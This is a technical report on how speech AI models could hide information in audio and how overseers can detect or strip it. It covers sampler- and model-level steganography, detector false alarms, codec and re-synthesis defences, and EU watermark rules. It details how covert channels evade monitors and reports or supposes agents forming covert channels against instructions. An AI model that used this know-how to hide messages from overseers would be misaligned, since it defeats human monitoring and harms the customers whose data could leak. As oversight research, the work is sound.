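- The accomplices need a secret key that they agreed on beforehand, so that the message looks random. In a test with images, Chen and colleagues used unencrypted messages that had twice as many ones as zeros, and the detection error fell to between 10% and 15%.
- The sender has to control the random draws. A customer who talks to a voice agent can't do this, and neither can the model, unless it can influence the sampler.
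- The receiver needs an identical model, with the same text and settings, in order to calculate the same probabilities as the sender.
- The audio has to arrive without loss, because one changed sample can make the rest of the message unreadable.

The key and the control over sampling keep the message secret, and the identical model and lossless delivery only let the accomplice decode it. If a phone line damages the audio, the accomplice may be unable to decode the message, but the overseer still can't detect it. A company could therefore break such a channel without knowing it existed.

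A receiver with the same model as the sender may still fail to recover a message, because different processors round numbers differently, which slightly changes the probabilities. In Fleshman's tests on text, two older methods recovered every message when the sender and receiver used the same type of graphics processor, but none when they used different types. His own method, published in November 2026, tolerates these differences and can work even when the receiver has a different language model.

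Overseers of text systems can't rely on mismatched hardware to block hidden messages. It is unclear whether this is true of speech, where the receiver must also recover the audio tokens from the sound.

The guarantee also applies only to tests on the output, so replaying the conversation on a trusted machine could still expose interference with the random draws.

### When the model does the hiding

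The proofs assume that the model's probabilities don't depend on the secret, so the guarantee doesn't automatically carry over to model-level hiding.

Suppose a voice agent chooses between a short and a long pause. It picks the long one 60% of the time when the customer's account has a fraud warning, and 40% of the time when it doesn't. An overseer can detect this by comparing calls from customers with and without a warning. The relative entropy between the two groups is about 0.12 bits per pause, which adds up to ten bits after about 85 pauses.

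However, the overseer has to suspect that the pauses depend on fraud warnings. If half of the test accounts have a warning, half of the pauses are long, and the overall numbers look unremarkable. There may also be no clean version of the model to compare with, because the model may have behaved like this since its release. A detector trained on the model's ordinary output would then treat the signal as normal.

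Comparing the calls may still provide a clue. In a call with 100 pauses, a model that was equally likely to choose a long or short pause each time would usually produce between 40 and 60 long ones, most often close to 50. This model would produce about 40 in some calls and about 60 in others. An overseer who plotted the counts would see two groups of calls, even without knowing about fraud warnings, but would first have to think of counting long pauses.

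The accomplices could remove even this clue by sharing a secret key that determines whether a long pause counts for or against a warning at each point in the call. The pauses would look random to anyone without the key. If the key is indistinguishable from chance, the relative entropy can be zero, as in sampler-level hiding.

It is much less clear that a model could do this. It would have to store the key in its weights or find it in its instructions, and apply it correctly while producing normal speech. Two copies of the same model have the same weights, so they could share a key without exchanging one. But the developer has the weights too, and might be able to find the key there. Any mistake in applying the key could leave statistical evidence.

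Model-level hiding is not always detectable, but there is no general guarantee that it will stay secret. A signal that works without a key is detectable in principle, because the sound must vary measurably with the hidden message. In practice, finding it depends on which comparisons the overseer makes, unless they have a test that doesn't require speech known to contain no hidden message.

### Most alarms would be false

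Suppose a good detector catches 95% of calls with a hidden message and raises a false alarm on 1% of clean calls. If one call in 10,000 contains a message, a million calls include 100 with a message and 999,900 without. The detector catches 95 of the 100 but also flags 9,999 clean calls, so only about one alarm in 106 is real.

Laboratory tests don't show this problem because they usually contain equal numbers of clean and altered clips. In Hemis and colleagues' hardest test on ten-second clips, the detector missed 80 of 1,583 altered clips and flagged 72 of 1,583 clean ones. Its accuracy was about 95%, but in real use, where few clips are altered, almost all of its alarms would be false.

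| Detector | Messages caught in a million calls | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% detection, 1% false alarms | 95 | 9,999 | 1 in 106 |
| Hemis and colleagues, 20% embedding, one ten-second clip per call | 95 | About 45,500 | 1 in 480 |
| 95% detection, 0.01% false alarms | 95 | 100 | About 1 in 2 |

All of these figures are based on the assumption that one call in 10,000 contains a message, but nobody knows the true rate. If the rate were one in a million, the detector in the first row would raise more than 10,000 false alarms for every correct one.

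Longer calls are more likely to set off a false alarm if the detector checks each clip separately. A five-minute call has 30 ten-second clips. If each clean clip has a 4.5% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, three-quarters of clean five-minute calls would set off at least one. The overseer would do better to combine the scores from the whole call before deciding.

The last row of the table requires a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, which is hard even to measure. Hemis and colleagues report no errors on ten-second clips at the two highest embedding rates. But if those tests also had 1,583 clean clips, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.19%, at 95% confidence. That would be about 1,900 false alarms in a million calls, or 19 for every real one. To confirm a rate below one in 10,000, they would have needed about 30,000 clean clips with no false alarms.

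False alarms also make it hard to search images for hidden messages. *The Need for Steganalysis in Image Distribution Channels* (Steinebach, Liu and Ester, 2019) notes that people share up to 100 million new pictures a day on social networks, so even a low false-alarm rate is a serious problem. At a rate of 1%, investigators would have to check up to a million falsely flagged pictures every day.

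One response is to run a second detector on the flagged calls. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated to the first detector's, it would flag 90 of the 95 real messages and only 100 of the 9,999 false alarms, so almost half of the remaining alarms would be real. But the mistakes are likely to be related, since an unusual voice or a noisy line could confuse both detectors. A second check helps most when it uses different evidence, such as the account data or the server's logs.

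### Combining evidence from many calls

Leaking a large file through a voice service would probably take many calls. An overseer can then check whether a group of calls looks suspicious, instead of judging each call separately.

In *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, Ker studied this problem for images. He argued that one ordinary image doesn't contain enough evidence to detect a hidden message with a false-alarm rate as low as one in 100,000, unless the hiding method is badly flawed, but that a set of images can provide enough. He assumed that the overseer has an imperfect detector that estimates how much hidden data each image contains, and compared several ways to combine the estimates. In tens of millions of simulated tests, combining the estimates detected hidden messages very reliably, even when the messages took up a tiny part of the available space.

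The sender's best strategy depends on how the overseer combines the estimates. If the overseer only counts how many images have an estimate above zero, the sender should fill a few images to the limit and leave the rest clean, because a full image counts no more than a slightly suspicious one. If the overseer averages the estimates, how the sender spreads the data makes no difference. A voice provider would therefore be wise to use more than one rule.

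Ker also found that the amount a sender can safely hide grows only with the square root of the number of images. With 100 times as many images, averaging typically reduces random errors in the estimates by a factor of ten, so the sender has to hide a tenth as much in each image to stay equally safe. If the same rule holds for speech, a sender who can safely hide 1,000 bits in one call can safely hide only 10,000 bits in 100 calls, or 100 bits per call.

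Evidence may build up more slowly than this if the detector occasionally gives wildly wrong estimates, as Ker found some image detectors do. The overseer also has to group the right calls together, such as those from one compromised server. An overseer who doesn't know which server is compromised might mix its calls with thousands of clean ones, which would dilute the evidence.

The square-root rule applies to hiding methods that leave some statistical trace. If a method doesn't change the distribution of the audio, each call contributes zero bits of relative entropy, and the audio of a million calls contains no more evidence than the audio of one.

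## What do compression and re-synthesis do to hidden information?

A company can destroy a hidden message without finding it, just as a prison warden can by having every letter retyped. Voice systems already do some of this by accident, because the audio goes through several processing steps before reaching the listener, and most of them discard detail. Residual capacity is the amount of hidden information the audio can still carry after such a step.

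The best measurements of what survives compression and re-synthesis come from watermarks, which developers design to withstand processing. A hidden message would probably survive less well than a watermark if its sender hadn't planned for the processing, but it might survive better if the sender knew exactly which steps the audio would go through.

Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, classified 22 watermarking schemes and reproduced nine that had public code. They watermarked recordings from two speech datasets and one singing dataset, then applied 22 types of distortion in 109 configurations. These included adding noise, playing the audio through a loudspeaker and re-recording it, and regenerating the speech with AI. None of the nine schemes withstood every distortion tested.

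### Resampling, call codecs and noise suppression

A speech model may produce 24,000 samples per second, while an ordinary phone line carries 8,000. Audio at the lower rate can't contain frequencies above 4,000 Hz, so anything hidden above that is lost. Resampling also computes new values for the remaining samples, which scrambles their last bits. This would destroy data hidden by the self-embedding method, which stored nearly 1,000 useful bits per second in those last bits. It would also destroy a message hidden in the random draws of WaveNet or WaveRNN, because the receiver needs the exact samples to read it.

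Watermarks usually survive resampling because their designers put them in more durable parts of the sound. In *CRAW*, Chernin and Fetaya (2026) tested their own watermark and five others on 2,620 speech clips. They measured detection by the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector and lower for one that misses marked clips or flags unmarked ones. After they reduced the audio to 8,000 samples per second and converted it back, five of the six watermarks scored at least 0.99, and the sixth scored 0.738.

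The damage from conventional codecs, such as MP3 and Opus, which is common in internet calls, depends on the bitrate. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (Juvela, 2026) tested two established watermarks, WavMark and AudioSeal, with detectors set to flag 1% of unmarked clips. Both detectors still found every marked clip after Opus compression at 32,000 bits per second. When Chernin and Fetaya used MP3 to compress speech to only 8,000 bits per second, AudioSeal scored 0.858 and WavMark scored zero.

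Noise suppression is a greater threat to hidden signals, because a neural network that removes background noise may remove a faint signal too. Chernin and Fetaya added noise to watermarked speech, at about a third of the speech's power, and then cleaned the audio with a denoising network. Among the watermarks they tested, AudioSeal's score fell to 0.079 and WavMark's to zero, while AWARE scored 0.863. The added noise may have caused part of the damage, but their tests without a denoiser used much weaker noise, so the two effects can't be separated. Noise suppression on a quiet call might do less harm.

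### What a neural codec discards

A neural codec is more destructive because it regenerates the waveform from audio tokens. Small changes can vanish when the codec replaces its measurements with the nearest codebook entries (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness*).

Rounding works in a similar way. Suppose a codec could store only whole numbers, and a hidden signal changed a value from 1.2 to 1.3. Both values round to 1, so the change would disappear. A change from 1.4 to 1.6 would survive, because 1.4 rounds to 1 and 1.6 rounds to 2. Real codecs work with long lists of numbers instead of single values, but a hidden change still survives only if it changes the tokens.

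Juvela passed watermarked speech through Mimi, the codec in Moshi, at Moshi's rate of 1,100 bits per second. The detectors then found AudioSeal in 1.3% of watermarked clips and WavMark in 0.21%. These rates are no better than chance, so the codec had made both watermarks undetectable to these detectors.

Other codecs did less damage. AudioSeal's detector still found 100% of marked clips after the neural codec DAC at 8,000 bits per second. After EnCodec, another neural codec, it found 99.2% at 12,000 bits per second and 62.7% at 6,000. AudioSeal's training had included EnCodec, which probably helped. A company that adds a neural codec to its voice service would therefore have to test whether that codec removes hidden signals at the bitrate the service uses.

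### Watermarks trained against codecs

Developers can make a watermark more durable by including a codec when they train the watermarking system. One network adds the mark, the codec processes the audio, and a second network is trained to read the mark from the result. Training both networks over many rounds pushes the mark into parts of the sound that the codec keeps.

Chernin and Fetaya started from an older design, Timbre Watermarking, which scored 0.077 after EnCodec at 6,000 bits per second. They trained it against a wider range of distortions, including one neural codec, FACodec. The score after EnCodec rose to 0.994, although EnCodec wasn't part of the training.

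The training made the speech sound worse. On PESQ, an automatic measure of speech quality with a maximum of about 4.5, the score fell from 4.02 to 3.06. The researchers recovered nearly all of this loss with three further changes:

- The detector learned to give more weight to some moments of the recording than to others.
- The software removed the watermark from the 10% of the sound where it did the most harm to quality.
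- An error-correcting code repeated each bit of the message three times.

The finished system, CRAW, had a PESQ score of 4.01 and a detection score of 0.982 after EnCodec. The simple repetition code worked better than two more sophisticated codes, because neural codecs spread errors fairly evenly through the message.

In *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis*, Brulec, Karawade and Kinzinger (2026) added a 16-bit message to EnCodec's internal representation of the sound, just before the decoder turns it into a waveform. They trained one version against EnCodec and another only against ordinary distortions such as noise and filtering. The table shows how much codec training helped in four of the studies. The Chernin and Fetaya figures compare the older design with the finished CRAW system, and the "before" figure from Hu and colleagues comes from a version trained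 with less emphasis on EnCodec.

| Study | Test codec, with bits per second where stated | Was it in the training? | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernin and Fetaya | EnCodec, 6,000 | No | F1 score | 0.077 | 0.982 |
| Chernin and Fetaya | TiCodec | No | F1 score | 0.029 | 0.838 |
| Juvela | EnCodec, 6,000 | No | Marked clips found | 1.4% | 97.9% |
| Juvela | Mimi, 1,100 | Yes | Marked clips found | 0.9% | 83.6% |
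| Juvela | NanoCodec, 1,890 | No | Marked clips found | 1.8% | 77.2% |
| Brulec and colleagues | EnCodec, 24,000 | Yes, in simplified form | Complete messages recovered | 63.1% | 84.0% |
| Brulec and colleagues | EnCodec, 6,000 | Yes, in simplified form | Complete messages recovered | 13.1% | 37.0% |
| Hu and colleagues | EnCodec | Yes | Bits recovered | 78.8% | 97.1% |

*NeuMark* (Wu, Huang and Toda, 2026) spreads a 16-bit message over all eight layers of a codec's internal representation. After EnCodec compression at 6,000 bits per second, its detector recovered 98% of the bits, compared with 61% for AudioSeal and 50% for WavMark, which is no better than guessing. NeuMark also recovered nearly every bit after compression with DAC, a codec it wasn't trained on.

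But NeuMark failed on speech compressed with WavTokenizer, a codec that turns speech into a single stream of tokens. It recovered only 54% of the bits, and none of the other six systems in the test did better than 55%.

Training a watermark against one codec can also fail to protect it against another. Juvela trained one watermark against the low-bitrate codec Mimi and detected it in 96.7% of clips after Mimi, but in only 2.3% after SNAC, another low-bitrate codec. Training against both raised the detection rate after SNAC to 80.0% but lowered it after Mimi to 83.6%. The watermark trained against both was detected in 50.9% of clips after two randomly chosen codecs in a row, and in 21.9% after three.

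An overseer could use this weakness by changing codecs without notice, so that accomplices couldn't train against the right one. But each extra codec may make the voice sound worse, and a company would have to measure the effect on its own calls.

A signal that can survive a neural codec may also be easier to detect. Judging by the signal-to-noise figures that Chernin and Fetaya report, CRAW's changes to the audio have about nine times the energy of the older watermark's. Listeners may not notice the changes, but the extra energy gives a statistical detector more signal to measure. These studies didn't test whether someone without the proper detector could find the marks.

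### Signals made of audio tokens

Brulec and colleagues hadn't trained one version of the watermark to survive EnCodec compression, but it was still detectable in 90.5% of clips after EnCodec compressed them at 6,000 bits per second. To find out why, they compared the watermark's changes with random changes of the same size. At 24,000 bits per second, about 46% of the watermark's change survived, measured along its original direction, compared with 24% of the random change. EnCodec tends to keep changes that resemble the features it uses to encode speech.

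Speech models generate audio by choosing tokens that a codec can represent, so a message hidden in the choice of tokens may survive another pass through a similar codec better than one added to the finished waveform. None of these studies tested this. Re-encoding changes some tokens, so a distribution-preserving method that needs every token intact could still fail, while a model-level signal that shifts the probabilities of many tokens could tolerate some errors.

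### How much of a message gets through

Published results for a watermark can seem contradictory because studies define detection differently. After EnCodec compression at 6,000 bits per second, Juvela detected AudioSeal in 62.7% of clips and Brulec and colleagues detected it in 60.5%, but Chernin and Fetaya reported an F1 score of only 0.150. The first two studies tested whether the mark was present, while Chernin and Fetaya based detection on the number of correct message bits. The codec left a trace of the watermark but destroyed most of its content, and Brulec and colleagues recovered the complete message in only 0.1% of clips.

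Whether a message seems to survive also depends on how it is read. Juvela found WavMark in 99.37% of clips after DAC, while Brulec and colleagues found it in none. They used different versions of DAC and also read the mark differently. Brulec and colleagues required an exact match with a fixed 16-bit pattern, whereas Juvela averaged evidence over the whole recording and counted how many bits matched. An overseer who tests a defence with only one decoder may therefore conclude that it removed a message that a better decoder could still recover.

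Residual capacity is a better measure because it doesn't depend on one decoder. If each bit arrives wrong with probability p, and the errors are independent, the capacity per transmitted bit is

C = 1 − p × log2(1/p) − (1 − p) × log2(1/(1 − p))

At 50% accuracy C is zero, because the received bits are no better than coin flips. Hu and colleagues used 32-bit messages in clips of up to 2.5 seconds. With 78.8% of the bits correct, each message could deliver about 8 bits of reliable information, and with 97.1% correct, about 26 bits, more than three times as much. NeuMark's 54% accuracy after WavTokenizer leaves less than a tenth of a bit from a 16-bit message. These figures assume an ideal error-correcting code, which works well only across many messages.

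Even when a watermark's message is unreadable, an accomplice can send information by switching the mark on and off. After EnCodec compressed the audio to 3,000 bits per second, Brulec and colleagues recovered the complete message in only 4.1% of clips, but their detector still found the mark in 54.6% of marked clips and flagged 1.3% of unmarked ones. At those rates, the presence or absence of the mark could convey about 0.3 bits per three-second clip, or 6 bits per minute. A 128-bit key would take about 20 minutes. Without compression, the same watermark can deliver up to 320 bits per minute, about 50 times as much. Even at the lower rate, a five-minute call could reveal whether an account has a fraud warning.

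### Pitch and pauses

The steps that remove fine detail leave most signals hidden in prosody intact. For example, the watermarks of Çelik and colleagues and of Mou and colleagues survived compression. But those studies don't show how many bits of an unknown message in pitch or pauses would survive a codec that compresses as heavily as Mimi or WavTokenizer.

A defender could alter prosody directly by changing the timing of the speech. Wu and colleagues played watermarked speech at 0.8 to 1.2 times its normal speed. WavMark and AudioSeal, which had survived almost every other ordinary distortion, then recovered about 50% of the bits correctly, while NeuMark recovered 82%.

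However, these watermarks probably failed because their detectors could no longer find where each part of the signal began. A code that uses long and short pauses would be easier to recover, because a change of speed scales all the pauses by the same factor, so the long ones stay longer. To remove this code, a defender would have to change each pause separately or replace all of them with pauses that don't depend on the original speech.

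### Speaking the transcript again

The most thorough defence is to discard the audio and have a text-to-speech model read the transcript in a fixed voice. This removes information hidden in the fine detail and the prosody, because neither reaches the new model. Wen and colleagues describe text-to-speech as a way to remove watermarks, and explain that when a model works directly from text, its output contains none of the original audio.

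A defence of this kind could work as follows:

1. The speech-to-speech model produces an answer.
2. A trusted server takes the words, either from the model's own text or by transcribing the audio.
3. A text-level monitor checks the words.
4. A separate text-to-speech model reads them aloud, and the caller never receives the original audio.

The third and fourth steps also fix an existing monitoring problem, which is that the original model can say one number aloud while its transcript gives another. With these steps, the new voice reads the same text that the monitor checks. The text-to-speech model can still misread a word, but the original model could control that error only through the text.

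Re-synthesis should use a voice fixed in advance, because a system that copied the speaker's voice from the incoming audio might copy a hidden signal too. Wen and colleagues describe watermarks that people add to their recordings so that a model trained on those recordings will reproduce the mark. The text-to-speech model also needs its own trusted sampler, or an intruder could hide a new message in the clean speech.

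Text-to-speech models often pause at commas and raise the pitch at question marks, so the original model could still control some of the new voice's prosody through its punctuation. The server could remove the punctuation and restore it with a separate program, though the phrasing would be somewhat less natural. The server would also have to control when each answer starts. If the new voice began speaking as soon as the text arrived, the delay before the answer could still carry a message.

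This defence would remove much of the advantage of a speech-to-speech model, because the system would behave more like a cascaded one. It would have to wait for at least a few words before it could read them aloud naturally, and it would struggle with the interruptions and murmurs of a full-duplex conversation. A company could reserve the defence for sensitive calls, such as those in which the agent can access passwords or medical records.

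### Hidden codes in the wording

Reading out a transcript doesn't remove information hidden in the choice of words. "Your refund went through" and "We've sent your refund" mean almost the same thing, so the choice between them could convey one bit. If a model had one bit of free choice per word at 150 words per minute, its wording could carry 150 bits per minute, about twice the rate in the example with pitch and pauses at phrase boundaries. Its actual freedom depends on the conversation and would be small when an agent reads out a legal notice.

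A company can reduce this capacity by having another model paraphrase the text before the new voice reads it. *Preventing Language Models from hiding their reasoning* (2023) tested this defence. GPT-4 answered questions while several methods hid random bits in its answers, which were about 750 bytes long. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, then paraphrased the answers, and a decoder tried to recover the bits.

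Every form of paraphrasing removed a substantial part of the hidden information. The most effective form was giving GPT-3.5 the original question and telling it to keep only what was relevant to the answer. On a set of mathematics questions, this removed almost all of the hidden information. Only two hiding methods still got more than a negligible amount through. In one, the model hid the message in acronyms, and in the other it used a private scratchpad to plan where to put the message.

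The paraphrases were measurably worse than the original answers, even when those answers contained no hidden message. At the prices and speeds of October 2023, paraphrasing would have added about 5% to the cost of generating an answer and about 50% to the time. The delay matters more in a phone call than in a written report.

Re-speaking and paraphrasing both replace the form of an answer and keep its content, but the trusted model receives different inputs. In re-speaking, the text-to-speech model never receives the original sound, so it can't pass on a message that exists only there. A paraphrasing model receives the words that contain the message, and may accidentally preserve the choices of wording that encode it.

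A paraphraser also has to preserve some choices on purpose. If three appointments are free at a clinic, the one that a voice agent offers first can carry up to 1.6 bits of hidden information, and the paraphrase has to offer the same appointment. A weak paraphraser might also be unable to replace some choices without spoiling the answer, such as the illustration for an abstract idea or a large prime number in a cryptographic program, which are both examples from the 2023 study.

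The table compares the likely effects of these defences. The entries for prosody and wording are mostly inferences from how each step works, because the studies focus on fine detail or on written text.

| Step | Fine detail | Pitch and pauses | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Removes high frequencies and exact sample values | Stay | Stays |
| Opus or MP3 | Remove some; well-designed marks often survive | Stay | Stays |
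| Noise suppression | Removes many faint signals | Mostly stay | Stays |
| Neural codec | Removes most signals not designed for it | Mostly stay | Stays |
| Re-speaking from the transcript | Removed | Removed, except through punctuation and reply timing | Stays |
| Paraphrasing, then re-speaking | Removed | Removed, with the same exceptions | Reduced; choices of content stay |

### Legal duties to mark synthetic audio

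Processing that removes unauthorised signals can also remove a legally required watermark. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio to mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect that it is artificial. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible.

According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, these duties took effect on 2 August 2026. For systems on the market before then, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* gave providers until 2 December 2026 to comply. Both dates have passed, so the duty covers older voice systems as well as new ones. It also applies to providers outside the EU if people use the output there. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

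The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. It generally requires audio to be marked with both digitally signed metadata, where the file format supports it, and a watermark that people can't hear. An ordinary phone call can't carry an audio file's metadata, so in practice the watermark would have to identify the speech as synthetic.

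The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the Code requires marks to withstand typical processing and deliberate removal. Signatories must also prohibit removal in their acceptable use policies. A business that buys a voice service and then cleans its audio to block hidden messages might therefore break the provider's terms, even with a legitimate reason.

According to a measure quoted by IPTC, a standards body for the news media, the Code also requires signatories to keep existing metadata marks on content that their AI systems take in and transform, as far as technically feasible. The quoted measure doesn't mention watermarks. But if a text-to-speech model converts a transcript to speech, the output is new synthetic audio, which the model's provider must itself mark.

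A provider can avoid most of this conflict by cleaning the audio first and adding the watermark last. This order is harder to arrange when another company cleans the audio, since it may not have the provider's watermarking software. That company could ask the provider to clean the audio before watermarking it, or use a text-to-speech service that adds its own watermark.

Keeping the original watermark also has a disadvantage. Many watermarks hold a short message, so an intruder who controlled the watermarking software could put stolen data there, and a cleaning system that preserved the watermark would preserve the data too. Replacing it with a new watermark that has the same fixed content on every call would still mark the audio without leaving room for stolen data.

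The marking duty exempts output that passes only between machines, is processed automatically and is not exposed to people. A voice agent's call with a customer doesn't qualify, because the customer hears it. A negotiation between two voice agents might qualify if nobody listens to the call or a recording of it. A company could then strip out every hidden signal without having to put a watermark back, or have the agents exchange text instead.

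## Would a speech model hide information, and has one been seen to?

People have hidden messages in the output of speech models since at least 2018. No speech model is known to have hidden information without a person designing the method. The nearest evidence comes from text, where language models can hide short messages if someone asks or trains them to. Whether a speech model would do the same depends on how the information gets into the sound.

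### Three routes into the sound

A model's speech can carry hidden information because someone arranged for it to, because training rewarded the model for sending it, or because the model's tone reveals something nobody meant it to send. A long pause could have any of these causes, so an investigator who finds a signal in the audio still has to work out where it came from.

Someone can make a speech model hide information even if the model has no tendency to do so. An intruder could alter the sampler, plant examples in the training data, or add a line to a voice agent's instructions that tells it to vary its speaking style according to a fact about the customer. Wang and colleagues hid messages in WaveRNN's speech by replacing only the sampler. This kind of interference leaves traces outside the audio. A developer can replay logged conversations to expose an altered sampler, and can search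 the instructions and training data for additions. If planted examples are responsible, the signal should disappear when the developer retrains the model without them.

Training can reward hidden signals even if nobody wants them. Developers often use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Suppose a company trains two voice agents together. One talks to customers and has access to their spending history, which it must not disclose. The other receives the recording and decides what to offer, and both agents score higher when the customer buys. A text-level monitor lowers the score if the first agent mentions spending. A code could then develop gradually:

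1. By chance, the first agent speaks slightly faster to customers who spend a lot.
2. The second agent makes slightly better offers when its decisions take the speed into account.
3. The extra sales raise the score, so training strengthens both the difference in speed and the response to it.

The monitor would find nothing wrong, because the words never mention spending. This example is hypothetical, but neural networks can learn to hide speech when their training score depends on it. *Hide and Speak* (2019) trained networks to conceal one or more spoken messages inside a recording of another speaker and to recover them afterwards. Concealment was part of the goal there, while in the sales example it would be a side effect of rewarding sales and penalising certain words.

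A developer could compare saved versions of the model to show that training had rewarded a signal. If it had, the signal should be weak or absent at the start and grow as the score rises. It should also fail to develop in a second training run where the receiving agent gets only the transcript. Outsiders can't do either test, because companies rarely release intermediate versions of a commercial model or details of how they scored it.

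A speech model could leak information without an accomplice or a reward for doing so. Speech models learn from recordings of people, who tend to slow down when they are unsure and sound tense when they have bad news. A model that imitates these habits might sound hesitant when its context contains a fraud warning, even if it was told not to mention the warning. The closest documented case is GPT-4o's occasional imitation of the user's voice. But that revealed to users only what their own voices sounded like, so it isn't evidence that tone gives away confidential facts.

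Even a small leak can matter over a whole call. Suppose an agent's speaking rate varies independently from sentence to sentence, following a bell curve, and a fraud warning shifts the average by half a standard deviation. A caller who knew the averages with and without a warning could guess from one sentence whether there was one, and would be right about 60% of the time. With 27 sentences, or less than three minutes of speech, that would rise to about 90%.

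An overseer can look for a leak by adding or removing the warning while keeping the words fixed, and measuring whether the voice changes. If it changes even in versions of the model that never trained with a partner, a leak is the most likely explanation. It is harder to rule out that a rewarded signal began as a leak, because reinforcement learning could strengthen an accidental habit.

### Looking for a case in speech

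Two searches of the preprint server arXiv, one limited to papers from June 2025 onwards, found no experiment in which a speech model hid information by a method that people hadn't designed. They returned studies of text agents and of human-designed ways to hide data in audio. The searches didn't cover news reports or companies' own publications, so they could have missed a case reported only there.

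The lack of a known case is weak evidence that speech models don't hide information, because few people seem to have checked. The large developers' system cards describe no test for it.

Human-designed methods require a lot of preparation to make a hidden message readable. In *Distribution-Preserving Steganography Based on Text-to-Speech Generative Models* (2018), for example, the receiver needs WaveNet's input text to decode the message and recovers it by running speech recognition on the clip. Because speech recognition makes mistakes, the sender first checks that the software transcribes each clip correctly. A speech model that hid messages without human help would need a substitute for this preparation or a much simpler code.

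To show convincingly that a speech model can hide information, researchers would put a secret in the model's context without supplying a code in its instructions or training data. They would keep the spoken words the same for every value of the secret. A receiver would then have to recover the secret more often than chance from the audio, but not from the transcript. If the secret were a single bit, 60 correct answers out of 100 would be suggestive but not conclusive, because guessing would do at least that well about 3% of the time. The researchers would also have to rule out an accidental leak, perhaps by testing whether the signal grew when the model had a reason to send it.

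### GibberLink

In 2025, Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko built GibberLink, a well-known case of voice agents exchanging data through sound, at a London hackathon run by the voice software company ElevenLabs. Nothing about it was secret, although it is sometimes described as a secret AI language. ElevenLabs' *What happens when two AI voice assistants have a conversation?* describes the demonstration, in which one agent had instructions to book a hotel room for a wedding and the other played the hotel's booking system. The developers told both agents to switch to a sound-based protocol if they believed the other party was also an AI agent, but didn't tell either agent that it was talking to one.

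The agents began in English. The customer's agent said it was an AI, and the hotel's agent asked about switching to GibberLink. The ElevenLabs voice call then ended, and the two language models continued the conversation in electronic chirps using ggwave, an existing open-source program for sending data as sound. During this exchange, the two devices displayed highlights in text, such as the number of guests and the dates.

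According to *Gibberlink*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, each agent could call the tool only after it had recognised the other as an AI and the other had confirmed the switch. Starkov compared the technique to the dial-up modems of the 1980s. The purpose was to avoid wasting computing power on generating human-like speech for a machine.

GibberLink differs from a hidden speech code in almost every respect. People designed it and published its source code, and the agents switched to it openly. Anyone in the room could hear the chirps, though ElevenLabs' *Gibberlink* notes that their meaning is for machines. ggwave, not the speech model, produced the chirps. The demonstration provides no evidence that speech models tend to invent codes.

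It does show that ordinary audio equipment can carry data between agents, since the chirps work through loudspeakers, microphones and phone connections. It could also cause problems for a text-level monitor that depends on speech recognition, because a recogniser trained on words can't be expected to decode chirps. A company that runs one of the agents can avoid this by monitoring the text its language model sends to ggwave.

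### What language models can do in text

In *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models*, Karpov, Adeleke and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could hide messages in ordinary-looking text under three conditions. In the first, they used reinforcement learning to train models to develop a hidden code. One model wrote a text containing a message, another tried to recover the message, and training rewarded accurate recovery. In the second, they asked models without this training to hide messages, sometimes letting them exchange messages beforehand. In the third, they put models in realistic situations where hiding their reasoning might be useful, but didn't ask them to hide it.

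When asked to hide messages with 24 bits of entropy, the commercial models reached up to 65% accuracy without detection. Twenty-four bits is about seven digits, less than half of a card number. The open models that Karpov and colleagues trained reached up to 60%, for messages with only 4 bits. With 4 bits there are 16 equally likely messages, so a receiver that guessed would be right about 6% of the time. If the wrong answers were spread evenly over the other 15 messages, 60% accuracy would convey about 1.5 bits per text.

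Karpov and colleagues called these abilities rudimentary, but found that models hid information much better when given explicit guidance. This matters most for the first route, because a person can supply the guidance. The figures are the best results from preliminary experiments with models now at least a year and a half old, so they are a poor estimate of the limits of current models.

Newer research suggests that some earlier tests measured the wrong thing. Most counted a success only if the receiving model recovered the message, so a failure could mean either that the sender never put the message in or that the receiver couldn't read it. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026) tests the two roles separately. A program with fixed rules checks whether the message can be reconstructed from the text, and a model then tries to decode it. The models sometimes represented messages in ways the researchers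 hadn't expected, and once the program recognised these, a different model ranked best at writing recoverable messages.

Researchers could easily make the same mistake with speech. If they used only an audio-language model as the receiver, they could miss a difference in pauses that ordinary software can measure.

*For Your Eyes Only* (2026) tested whether one copy of a model could put a signal in a text that another copy could identify, with no chance to agree on a code, no shared memory and no special training for the task. Most of the models managed this to some extent, though several failed consistently. When the sender also had to avoid detectable signals, most models did much worse, but one frontier model kept its nearly perfect score. This is a substantial change from the rudimentary abilities of 2025, though the two studies used different tasks, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

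In September 2026, Dineen, Ren and colleagues reported in *Despite Instructions* that some pairs of text agents formed covert channels while being monitored, even though their instructions prohibited disclosure. The following month, OpenAI reported in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that agents testing the company's defences had exchanged information between isolated tasks through shared hardware.

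It is uncertain how much of this carries over to sound. A language model's training data includes many descriptions of codes and ciphers, and the model can apply them to words, which it was trained to handle. A speech-to-speech model may have learned from the same descriptions but lack the precise control to apply them to pitch or timing. The Mandarin syllable watermark needed special training, which suggests that models don't develop this control automatically. A speech-to-speech model could also hide a message in its wording, without altering the sound.

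### Why it may not happen

Hiding a code in speech is harder than using other channels a voice agent may have. An agent with access to email or a shared database could leave a message there. One that can only talk could say a confidential number aloud, if nobody checks the transcript in time, or pass on a few bits by choosing which appointment to offer first.

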